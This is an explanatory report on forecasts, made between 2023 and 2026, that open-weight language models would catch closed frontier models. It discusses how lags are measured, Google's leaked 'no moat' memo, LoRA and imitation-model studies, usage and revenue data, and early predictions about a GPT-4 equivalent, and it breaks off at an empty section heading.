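# Forecasts that open AI models would catch the frontier, 2023 to 2026, and how they turned out

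## What counts as catching up, and how a prediction can be scored

A trained large language model is a file of numbers called parameters or weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass it on. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes this file, as Meta has done with its Llama models and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and Moonshot AI (Kimi) have done with many of their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models through an app or a programming interface but keep the weights private, so these models are called closed.

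Since 2023 the most capable publicly available model has nearly always been closed, and engineers, executives, forecasters and research institutes have predicted whether open-weight models would catch up. Their predictions range from a leaked 2023 Google memo to an extrapolation that named the exact day of parity. Both regulators and investors had a stake in the answer. Elizabeth Seger of the British think tank Demos told TIME in November 2024 that if the gap kept widening, any danger would appear first in closed models, which are easier to regulate, while a narrowing gap would force governments to consider open development, which has no central body to regulate. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the fear that cheap open models close enough to the best would turn AI models into a commodity and ruin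 the leading companies' margins.

Many of the predictions say "open source" where they mean open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which has long set the standard for the term in software, published a definition for AI in October 2024 that also requires the training data and the code. TIME pointed out that Llama does not meet this definition, because Meta releases only the weights and forbids some uses, including military ones. Meta replied that no single definition of open-source AI exists. This dispute hardly affects predictions about capability, since a model gets the same test score under any licence, but people must be able to download the weights for a model to count as open. Alibaba is known for open models, but Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max in its model table as available only through a programming interface, so a high score by that model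 would not count for the open side.

The frontier is the best score that any publicly available model has reached by a given date. GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues, and did not count toward the frontier during that time. Gaps to the frontier are therefore measured between releases, and the gaps between the laboratories themselves may be larger.

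### How to compute a lag

One can express the distance in points or in time. The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed and the best open-weight model on one date. For the lag, take the open model's score, go through the closed models in order of release, find the first one that scored as high or higher, and count the days between that release and the present. If C(s) is the best closed score by day s, and O(t) the best open score by day t, then

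score gap on day t = C(t) − O(t)

lag on day t = t − (the earliest s with C(s) ≥ O(t))

If no closed model has yet reached O(t), the open side is ahead and there is no lag to count.

The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka charts lags of this kind in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). By his count, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026, the day its weights came out, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 64 days earlier. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Between open releases, O(t) and the matching date in the past stay fixed, so the lag grows by one day every day. It drops when a better open model comes out, so a chart of the lag over the years has a sawtooth shape.

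Lags quoted only for release days are therefore the lowest in each cycle, since the lag grows until the next open release. Over Kimi's first 29 days the average lag was about 78 days, two weeks more than at release. The average also depends on the method. In October 2025 Epoch AI averaged over score levels, counting each level equally however long it stood as the open record. In May 2026 it averaged over calendar days, which gives more weight to long waits between releases.

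These measures all look backward. They show how long ago the frontier was at the level open models have now. Readers of a headline figure usually want to know how long open models will take to reach today's frontier, which nobody can measure until it happens. For example, Raschka's chart puts DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, 130 days behind. Counting back 130 days gives 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the model that introduced long step-by-step reasoning before an answer. So 130 days was both the backward-looking lag in January 2025 and the forward-looking wait in September 2024, though nobody could have known the figure in September.

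A measurement that open models are four months behind closed ones supports a forecast that they will reach today's frontier in four months only if the next lag is as long as the last. An average of past lags doesn't fully support the forecast either, because it excludes closed models that open ones have yet to match, and those may turn out to have the longer lags.

### Three readings of Llama 3.1 405B

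Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on 23 July 2024. How far behind was it?

Epoch AI's comparison, which TIME reported in November 2024, put Llama 3.1 405B about 16 months behind the first version of GPT-4. The model came out 497 days after GPT-4, which was released on 14 March 2023. Raschka's chart shows a lag of 71 days for the same model. In tests by Cloutier and colleagues, it was the first open-weight model to outperform GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model weaker than GPT-4.

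The 16 months and the 71 days are compatible, because the clock starts at different models. Epoch's comparison fixes the target beforehand and asks when an open model got there. Raschka starts from the score that Llama actually achieved and looks for its first closed equal; 71 days before 23 July is 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. Llama had overshot GPT-4, and Raschka's method gives it credit for the overshoot. One can see this on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI fits to each model from its results on many benchmarks:

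| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 14 March 2023 | 125.96 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.97 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | 9 April 2024 | 127.64 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.00 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open) | 23 July 2024 | 129.05 |

Closed models gained three points in the fourteen months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. When scores rise that slowly, a difference of one or two points in the open model's score shifts the matching date by months.

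Raschka's chart begins in May 2024, the same month as the closed model that Llama matched, so it may leave out an earlier closed model that already had Llama's score. If it does, 71 days is too short. Epoch's figures don't support this suspicion, since none of the earlier closed models in the table reaches Llama's 129.05. Unrounded, even GPT-4o scores slightly below Llama, and the first closed model above it is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would make the lag 33 days. This is only a cross-check, because Raschka used another index and Epoch has no score for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

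Small differences between these scores are unreliable anyway. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Llama 3.1 405B runs from 126.47 to 133.63, so the model could have been behind Claude 3 Opus or ahead of every closed model of the time. In October 2025, Epoch AI handled this uncertainty by counting differences that were not statistically significant as ties. Under that rule, Llama 3.1 405B tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, so the lag was zero until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. The rule also gives an earlier date for open models matching GPT-4, because DeepSeek-V2, released about 14 months after GPT-4, counts as tied with it at 125 points to 126.

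The GPT-3.5 Turbo result depends more on the choice of tests and models. Cloutier and colleagues used four benchmarks of the period: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), HumanEval (short programming tasks), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions). They rescaled the results so that the best was 100, and averaged the four. Llama 2 70B, Meta's open model of 2023, scored 39.9, GPT-3.5 Turbo 75.7, Llama 3.1 405B 86 and GPT-4o 95.5. Llama 3.1 therefore beat GPT-3.5 Turbo by about ten points, and its release in July 2024 is the first time an open model on their list did so. A longer list might well have given an earlier date. On Epoch AI's index, two open models of April 2024, Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B, had already passed the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Cloutier and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best open and closed models of a given moment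 is subjective.

Which measure to use depends on the prediction. A 2023 prediction that an open model would equal GPT-4 should be scored by the 16-month gap (or 14 months, if ties count). The 71-day gap and Epoch's tie are much better measures of how close open models were to the frontier in July 2024. The comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't suit either purpose well.

### Public and private benchmarks

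A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. If it is public, developers can train a model on the questions themselves, or on tasks made to resemble them, which raises its score without an equal gain on other tasks. Cloutier and colleagues describe developers building many training environments that closely mimic the benchmark's tasks and letting the model practise in them. Private benchmarks, whose questions or answers the testers hold back, make this harder.

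Tuning for public benchmarks would hardly change the measured lag if open and closed developers did it equally. Epoch AI cites evidence that they do not, and that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. Public tests would then understate the lag. Private tests have drawbacks too. Outsiders cannot check the questions for errors, and a tester who wants to keep the questions from a model's developer may have to run an open model on another company's servers, where a faulty set-up can lower its score.

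Composite indices often mix the two kinds. Version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, combines nine tests, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. One of them, a test of office work across simulated business software, uses 657 tasks that the public has never seen; others use published questions. The components also change between versions, so scores from 2024 and 2026 may not measure the same thing. Raschka therefore used the firm's Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate. Item response theory, which comes from school testing, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together, so it can place people who sat different exams on one scale if the exams overlap enough.

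The choice of index can double or halve the measured lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal web page that computes lags from the Intelligence Index, matches DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, with Claude 3 Opus. That gives a lag of 9.8 months, the longest in its series (the shortest is 2.2). On the SemiAnalysis tests, DeepSeek-V3 was about level with GPT-4o, which had been released a little over seven months earlier. On Epoch's index it scores above GPT-4o, and the first closed models to reach its score were only three and a half months old when it came out. Llama 3.1 405B had a long lag on WeirdML, a private set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, where it matched GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4's release, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*.

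### Scoring a prediction

Scoring a prediction requires its exact words, the date it was made, and its deadline, if it had one. It also requires knowing whether the target is fixed or moving. A fixed-target forecast says that open models will reach a named level, such as that of the original GPT-4. Because that level doesn't change while open models improve, the forecast will very probably come true eventually, so its score depends almost entirely on the deadline. A moving-target forecast concerns the gap between open models and the frontier at the time, and it may never come true. It can also be right on the day of an open release and wrong a month later, when the next closed model arrives, so it can only be scored if it specifies a date or an averaging period.

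Scoring a prediction also requires a test that the claim could pass or fail, and the outcome on that test. If the forecaster named a test, that test decides the verdict, even if a better one has appeared since. If the forecaster named none, the fair course is to try several reasonable tests. If they agree, the verdict is "right" or "wrong". The verdict is "partly right" if one part of the claim held and another failed, or if reasonable tests disagree. A claim is "not testable" if no outcome could have refuted it.

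Whether a prediction can be scored depends heavily on its wording. In November 2024, TIME wrote that if Meta released Llama 4 as an open model, "this gap could shrink even further", referring to Epoch AI's figure of one year. The prediction had a condition but no deadline or specified test, and the frontier it used as a target keeps moving. Meta released the weights in April 2025. On Epoch AI's index, the larger of the two models, Llama 4 Maverick, matched the score of closed models nearly seven months old. That gap is narrower than one year but far wider than the 33 days for Llama 3.1 on the same index. Because TIME wrote only that the gap "could" shrink, neither comparison refutes the prediction, and the verdict has to be "not testable".

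Some forecasters gave a probability, and this allows a finer score. The Brier score of one forecast is

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. For a set of questions one takes the mean.

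A single question shows very little about a forecaster's skill. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 60% while another says 90%. If the event happens, the overconfident forecaster gets the better score, 0.01 against 0.16. Over many such questions, the forecaster who says 60% does better, averaging 0.24 against 0.33. The questions also have to be independent. The release of Llama 3.1 405B settled questions about an open GPT-4 all at once, so a forecaster who scored well on every one of them had been right about only one event.

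## The leaked Google memo of 2023: "We have no moat"

An employee of Google, which sells closed models, made one of the earliest predictions that open models would win. On 4 May 2023 the research firm SemiAnalysis published an internal document by the employee, who believed that neither Google nor OpenAI could keep its lead. Patel and Ahmad (2023), who verified that the document was genuine, wrote in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* that an anonymous person had shared it on a public Discord server. They removed links to internal pages and changed the formatting but left the rest alone. They stressed that it was one employee's opinion, not Google's.

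The next day *‘We have no secret sauce’* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg report in Fortune, named the memo's author as Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer. He had posted the document on an internal system in early April, and colleagues had since shared it thousands of times. He had worked at Google since March 2019, according to Baker City Herald's *Google Employee Makes Scathing Criticism* (2023). Sernau did not respond to Bloomberg or Fortune, and he appears to have said nothing in public about the memo since.

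The published text can't be exactly what he posted in early April, because the timeline at the end runs to 15 April. He or a colleague probably added to it before it leaked.

The word "moat" comes from the investor Warren Buffett. It means a lasting advantage that protects a company's profits from competitors, such as patents, a strong brand or the lower costs that come with size (Daniel, 2023, *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*, Fortune). Sernau thought Google's models were still slightly better than open ones, but that nothing would keep them ahead.

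### Six weeks of open models

His evidence begins with LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week someone leaked them. LLaMA had learned to continue text but not to follow instructions or hold a conversation, so outsiders began to fine-tune it, which means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples. Sernau's timeline lists what they made:

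| Date in the memo | Model | What Sernau reported | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Alpaca (Stanford) | LLaMA that follows instructions; another developer repeated the training within hours on one graphics card | not given |
| 19 March | Vicuna (several universities) | "parity" with Google's chatbot Bard, in quotation marks | $300 |
| 25 March | GPT4All (Nomic) | a model, and a place to find others | $100 |
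| 3 April | Koala (Berkeley) | people preferred it to ChatGPT, or had no preference, more than half the time | $100 |
| 15 April | Open Assistant | 48.3% of human preferences, against 51.7% for ChatGPT | not given |

The memo also included a chart from the Vicuna announcement showing how GPT-4 had graded several models' answers. *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023) gives the scores as 68% for LLaMA, 76% for Alpaca and 92% for Vicuna, all open models with 13 billion parameters, compared with 93% for Bard and 100% for ChatGPT. Sernau had added labels putting Alpaca two weeks after LLaMA and Vicuna one week after Alpaca. The second interval looks too short, because the URL of the Vicuna announcement, which the memo links to, contains the date 30 March, 17 days after Alpaca.

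These comparisons were weaker than they looked. Sernau himself called Vicuna's evaluation method "suspect". Koala's result counts every tie in Koala's favour. If raters preferred Koala in 30% of cases, preferred ChatGPT in 45% and saw no difference in the other 25%, Koala would do at least as well as ChatGPT in 55% of cases, but ChatGPT would do at least as well as Koala in 70%. Nobody in the timeline compared an open model with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released on 14 March and which appears in the memo only as Vicuna's judge. The comparisons were with ChatGPT as most people then knew it, running on the older GPT-3.5.

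Sernau also cited the precedent of image generators. In 2022 the open model Stable Diffusion had attracted many developers, who built products and interfaces around it, and OpenAI's closed Dall-E lost most of its cultural importance. He thought language models had the same structure, though he granted that whether the outcome would be the same "remains to be seen".

### Low-rank adaptation, and why small models were supposed to win

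Fine-tuning had become so cheap because of a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model consists largely of matrices, big tables of numbers by which it multiplies its input. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. LoRA leaves the original matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, which are the only things that training changes:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The product BA then has the same shape as W, so one can simply add them. The number r, the rank, is small, often 8 or 16. Full fine-tuning has to adjust d × k values and LoRA only r × (d + k). For a matrix of 4096 by 4096 that is

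4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 values for full fine-tuning

8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 values for LoRA at rank 8

or 256 times fewer. Because training normally keeps several extra numbers in memory for each value it adjusts, a saving of this size can bring the job down from a cluster to one good graphics card. Sernau wrote of savings of up to several thousand times. At rank 1, the lowest possible, this matrix gives 2,048 times, so higher factors require wider matrices, or a choice to adapt only some of the model's matrices. The Next Platform, which credits the invention to Microsoft, describes LoRA as finding the parameters that need to change. That is a little misleading, since all the original parameters stay fixed.

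A rank of 8 is also a restriction, because the update can alter the matrix's output in only eight independent directions. Sernau had an answer to this. People can stack updates, one for following instructions, another for dialogue, another for the use of tools:

W′ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + BₙAₙ

The sum of many low-rank updates can have high rank, so in principle 512 updates of rank 8 could change a 4096-by-4096 matrix in any way. An update cost about $100 and took less than a day to train, so anyone with an idea could contribute one. A company that trains a giant model from scratch discards the old model and every improvement made to it. Sernau concluded that many fast, cheap improvements to a small model would overcome its disadvantage in size.

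The algebra is correct, but it doesn't prove his conclusion. It shows which matrices a stack of updates could produce, not that training will find the useful ones, and a new update can partly undo an earlier one. The conclusion also requires the gains to keep adding up. If fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model learned in its original training, the gains will level off at a ceiling that is higher for larger models.

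### Objections, and a test of the imitators

Patel and Ahmad wrote in their SemiAnalysis introduction that they disagreed with the memo, as did other researchers they had asked, but they kept their reasons for a separate article for subscribers. Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, told The Verge in July 2023 that he thought the memo was real, had not read it in detail, and disagreed with its conclusions. According to *That Google memo about having “no moat” in AI was real*, he argued more from Google's people and history than from the state of open models. He said Google and DeepMind had produced many of the field's breakthroughs, and he would bet on them to produce the next ones.

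Hazy Research (2023), a Stanford group whose work had gone into several open models, drew a distinction that has held up well. It argued that the big companies' technical moats were shrinking, and had perhaps been overstated to begin with, but that their business and resource moats would last.

The most careful reply, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), appeared the same month and cited the memo as an example of the belief it examined. Seven of its eight authors had built Koala, so they were unlikely to have been hostile to open models.

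Vicuna and Koala were trained partly on ChatGPT's answers, and Alpaca on those of another OpenAI model. Gudibande and colleagues made a series of such imitation models under controlled conditions. They fine-tuned three base models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, on between 0.3 and 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of the data was a broad mixture of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. For comparison, they had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of a public test called Natural Questions.

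About 70 crowd workers then compared ChatGPT's answers to 255 new prompts with an imitation model's, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, which was parity by the standard of the memo's own evidence.

The benchmarks gave a different picture. On Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31, the LLaMA models did as follows:

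| Base model | No imitation data | Broad ChatGPT conversations | Targeted factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Training the two models to imitate ChatGPT broadly made them worse at factual questions, but training them to imitate it specifically on those questions closed more than a third of the gap for the smaller model and nearly two thirds for the larger. Adding more of the broad data did not improve scores on tests of general knowledge and programming either, while using larger base models raised them steadily.

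Raters had missed this because the models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time. The model trained on the most imitation data did so 81% of the time, almost as often as a second answer from ChatGPT (83%). The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explained a machine learning method with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the imitation model's explanation was false throughout. Crowd workers without the expertise or time to check could easily mistake such an answer for a good one. The researchers had left out programming prompts because these workers could not judge them reliably. GPT-4 made much the same mistakes as a judge, which makes the Vicuna chart much weaker evidence.

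This is strong evidence against the claim that the best open models of spring 2023 were already about as good as ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence against the memo's forecast, because Gudibande and colleagues trained each model once, by straightforward copying, and did not stack updates from many contributors over months. They also acknowledge that ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions in training, and that learning from a stronger model's preferences, or choosing examples more cleverly, might have worked better than copying. But their results do suggest a ceiling that would undermine Sernau's argument, and they recommended building better base models, which he had called the hard path.

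### The gap closed, but by the hard path

Sernau wrote that the gap was "closing astonishingly quickly", and that open developers were doing in weeks what had taken Google months. He named no benchmark or date, so it is fair to test his claim against the two best-known closed models of the time. On Epoch AI's index, open models passed a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in April 2024, a year after he wrote. They matched GPT-4 about 14 months after its release if statistical ties count, or 16 months if they do not.

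Open models came much closer to the frontier than they were in early 2023, but there is little sign that the gap narrowed steadily after the middle of 2024, and it had not closed by late 2026. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. By Raschka's count, the lag on release day was only a week shorter for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026 than for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and it was longer for DeepSeek-R1, released between them. The memo's claim was right about the direction of change, but it greatly overestimated the pace and was wrong about where open models stood in 2023.

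Open models also advanced by a different route from the one he described. He expected individuals and research groups to make progress by improving small models with cheap updates. But well-funded companies built Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 and chose to give the weights away. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained from scratch, has over twenty times the 20 billion parameters he wanted Google to stay below. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion, although only about 37 billion are active for any one token.

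This difference matters for forecasts based on the memo. Because a handful of companies closed the gap, progress has depended on whether they could get enough computing power and kept publishing their weights. If thousands of hobbyists had been closing it instead, no single company could have stopped them.

### Small models and the secret sauce

The memo also claims that small models which developers can improve quickly will beat giant ones in the long run. Sernau also wrote "We have no secret sauce", meaning that Google had no technical knowledge that outsiders could not match.

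Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, offer the best evidence on both. They collected the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) and the scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log c + δ + ν + ε

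Here y is a model's score, corrected for guessing, and c is its training compute. δ depends only on the period of release, so it captures progress that all developers share. ν depends on the developer, and ε is the remaining variation specific to each model. A developer with a secret sauce would have a higher ν, because its models would score higher than others trained with the same compute in the same period. To make ν easier to interpret, the researchers convert it into a compute factor, 10 to the power ν/β, with small developers as the baseline.

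Differences between developers, ν, account for 14 to 34% of the variation in scores, depending on the sample. The published coefficients imply that a small developer would have needed about six times Google's compute to get the same score. The equivalent factor is about 5 for Meta and 7 for Alibaba's Qwen, both of which published weights. OpenAI's is about 10, but the margin of error is wide enough to include no advantage at all. Sernau's claim that Google had "no secret sauce" was therefore partly right, because Google had an advantage over a person with "an evening, and a beefy laptop" but no clear advantage over large developers of open models.

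It did not have the consequence he predicted, because Google and OpenAI also had an advantage in compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. Between Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period of their data, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6% and training compute grew by a factor of about 5,000. The added compute alone would account for a larger gain than this. GPT-4.5 was less efficient than OpenAI's other models would suggest, but its size made up for that.

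GPT-4 was already available in the first period, was better than Llama 2 and almost certainly took more compute, so the factor of 5,000 overstates how much compute grew at the frontier. The compute figures for closed models are outside estimates, but the main results hold without them. The study also leaves out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. When the researchers added the ten they had, compute became less dominant at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

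Small models improved a great deal over the same period. The compute that a major developer needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell by a factor of 50, or nearly 8,000 if small developers are included. Sernau was right that there was much to gain from small models. But the efficient small model in the comparison, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, scored 18%, less than a quarter of GPT-4.5's score. Giant models kept improving too, and no model in the size range he favoured had taken the lead by late 2026. His forecast had no deadline, but so far it has been wrong.

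### Who pays for a closed model

The memo claimed that people will not pay for a restricted model when free, unrestricted ones are comparable in quality. OpenAI did not look like a safe business when the memo leaked. Latent Space noted a news report from the same week that the company had lost $540 million the previous year.

By 2026 people were paying a great deal for AI. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was near $70 billion. Neither figure is audited, and both scale up recent sales to a full year. Sernau had asked who would pay for a Google product. SemiAnalysis, which published his memo, estimates that Google's Gemini models were bringing in $12 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Japanese editor 一色 in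 *GoogleはAI競争に負けたのか*.

These sums do not refute Sernau's claim by themselves, because it applies only when an open model of similar quality is available. Customers may have paid for closed models because they were better than any open one. Testing the claim requires cases in which customers paid for a closed model when they could have had an open one of similar quality for less.

The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue looked for such cases on OpenRouter, a site where developers can use and switch between many companies' models. From May to September 2025, closed models accounted for close to 80% of the tokens and nearly 96% of the revenue, MIT Sloan reports. Nagle's summary in the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* adds that closed models cost six times as much on average. Many customers were paying for a closed model when a cheaper open one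 had equal or better scores, and the researchers estimated that switching could save around 70%. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of world spending on running models, but its users should be unusually willing to try open ones, which makes their heavy use of closed models more significant.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same site, found that usage was almost unrelated to price. A model that was 10% cheaper had only about 0.5 to 0.7% more use. This is weaker evidence than it seems of how customers would respond to a price cut, because the study compared different models, and the expensive ones are often better.

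Sernau's claim was wrong for 2025 if "quality" means what the memo's own evidence measured. Benchmark scores may miss some of what customers value, such as reliability, support or the trust of a legal department, so one could defend the claim by saying that open models were not comparable in those respects. But every sale of a closed model would then show that the alternatives were not comparable, and nothing could disprove the claim.

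Usage then shifted quickly toward open-weight models. The investor Tunguz found that they had 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens in a snapshot from the summer of 2026. Their share also rose at Vercel, a company that routes requests from its customers' applications to AI models. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports a rise from 11% of tokens in April to 29% in June, and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a record 62% on 22 August.

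Spending shifted to open models much less than usage did. Their 29% of tokens in June brought in under 4% of spending, so customers paid on average about ten times as much for a closed token as for an open one. In July the open share of spending more than doubled, to 8.6%, and Vercel attributes over 90% of that growth to two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai. Both platforms serve developers who like to switch models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI still dominate among American businesses more widely. In data from the payments company Ramp, 6.1% of businesses that spend on AI paid for a platform that serves open models in July 2026, up from 4.5% in January.

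Customers seem to use open models for bulk work that those models do well enough, and to keep paying a premium for closed models to do the rest. That supports a weaker claim than Sernau's. The open models on these platforms also aren't free, because whoever hosts them charges for running them on expensive chips.

### OpenAI and Meta

Sernau's boldest claim was that open alternatives "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI unless it changed its stance. By late 2026 they had not done so. Google was behind, as he had feared, but it trailed other closed developers. The Indian Express' *Google’s DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, a Reuters report from August 2026, describes it as trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. The verdict on Sernau's claim is still "not testable", because no outcome could have refuted it. "Eventually" has no end date, and the condition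 is vague. OpenAI published the weights of two smaller models in August 2025 and kept its best ones closed, which could count as a change of stance or as none.

He called Meta "the one clear winner". Because outsiders were building on LLaMA's architecture, Meta could take their improvements into its own products, as he said Google had done with Chrome and Android. This was a fair description of April 2023, when Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala were all versions of LLaMA, but it was wrong as a forecast. The leading open models that Tunguz lists on OpenRouter since 2025 come from Chinese developers, among them DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent, and Llama had lost its lead well before then. Leaving Android means replacing a phone and its apps, but a developer on OpenRouter can change models by editing a line of code, and the leading open model has changed repeatedly.

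## Predictions about an open model equal to GPT-4, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and more than a year passed before most people in the field agreed that an open model had matched it. Sernau's timeline from that spring compared open models with the older ChatGPT. From the summer on, forecasters usually took GPT-4 as the target and the end of 2024 as the deadline.

OpenAI published little that would help others copy GPT-4. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, the company behind the open model GPT4All, complained that OpenAI's 98-page paper on GPT-4 disclosed nothing about the training data. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that the company withheld details mainly to keep commercial rivals from copying its achievement quickly. His concern suggests that he thought GPT-4 could be copied.

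OpenAI released several models under the GPT-4 name, which developers tell apart by date codes. The first was 0314, for 14 March 2023. GPT-4 Turbo followed in November (1106), with revisions in January 2024 (0125) and April, and GPT-4o came out in May. GPT-4o scores about three points higher than the first GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index. An open model could therefore equal one version and fall short of another, and forecasters often didn't specify which they meant.

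### The doubters

The most quoted doubt came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, though he was not talking about open models. At an Economic Times event in Delhi in June 2023, Rajan Anandan, a venture capitalist and former head of Google India, asked him about Indian startups that wanted to build foundation models, the large general models that others adapt to particular uses. According to Analytics Drift, Anandan asked where three very clever engineers with $10 million each, rather than $100 million, could build something substantial. Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models". In CoinGape's fuller quotation, he added that they shouldn't try, that it was their job to try anyway, and that he believed both.

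Later accounts left out much of this. DailyAI reported the remark as a judgement on Indian attempts to compete with OpenAI, and the head of the Indian company Tech Mahindra publicly accepted the challenge. Mathew (2025), in *‘Not possible to build AI with $10 mn’*, reported that the clip resurfaced in January 2025, around the time that DeepSeek's success had people arguing about how much a good model has to cost. Altman returned to India soon afterwards. Storyboard18's *Sam Altman clarifies AI cost remarks, says low-cost LLMs are now ‘doable’* (2025) reported his explanation that he had been speaking about cost at a particular time and that people had perhaps taken him out of context. He still thought it was expensive to stay at the frontier of pre-trained models.

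Altman claimed that a team with a small budget could not compete with OpenAI. That claim does not bear on whether a rich company would build a model as good as GPT-4 and give it away.

Sutskever discussed open models when he and Altman appeared at Tel Aviv University on 5 June 2023 (date from CFTAU's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman was hosted by Tel Aviv University*, 2023). Ishay Green, an open-source AI researcher in the audience, asked whether open models could match GPT-4 without further technical advances, or whether GPT-4 had some secret advantage. He also asked whether he was wasting his time installing a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna, a model family that Sernau had praised.

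Analytics India Magazine's *When Sam Altman was Stumped* attributes the answer to Sutskever. He said there would always be a gap between open and private models, and that it might even be growing. Each new network took more "effort, engineering and research" than the last, so open models would come less from small groups and more from large firms. The transcript in Longport's *OpenAI founder and chief scientist share the stage* (2023) includes an earlier part of the answer, where he allowed that an open model might one day reproduce what GPT-4 could do. He said this would take time, and seems to have meant that the companies with private models would have something stronger by then. The transcript reads like a translation back from Chinese and doesn't name the speakers, so its exact wording is unreliable, but this part fits the rest of the answer.

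Rob Toews, a partner at the venture capital firm Radical Ventures, made the most precise forecast that open models would not catch up. He predicted that the best closed models would "continue to meaningfully outperform the best open models in 2024 (and beyond)", though he wrote that many advocates of open models believed these were on track to overtake closed models, perhaps within the year. Radical Ventures' *10 AI Predictions for 2024* (2023) reprinted the highlights of his annual predictions in Forbes.

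He argued that following is easier than leading. Many people believed, though OpenAI had not confirmed it, that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the model's parameters for each token. Building GPT-4 this way would have been a large risk, because nobody had shown that the design would work at such a scale. The French startup Mistral took a much smaller risk when it released a mixture of experts months later. If following is so much easier, followers should reach GPT-4's level fairly soon. That is compatible with Toews's forecast, which compares the best open and closed models at the same time. By the time an open model equalled GPT-4, the best closed model might be better.

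None of the three said that open models would never equal GPT-4. Sutskever thought they might, Toews's reasoning implied that they probably would, and Altman had answered a different question.

### The optimists

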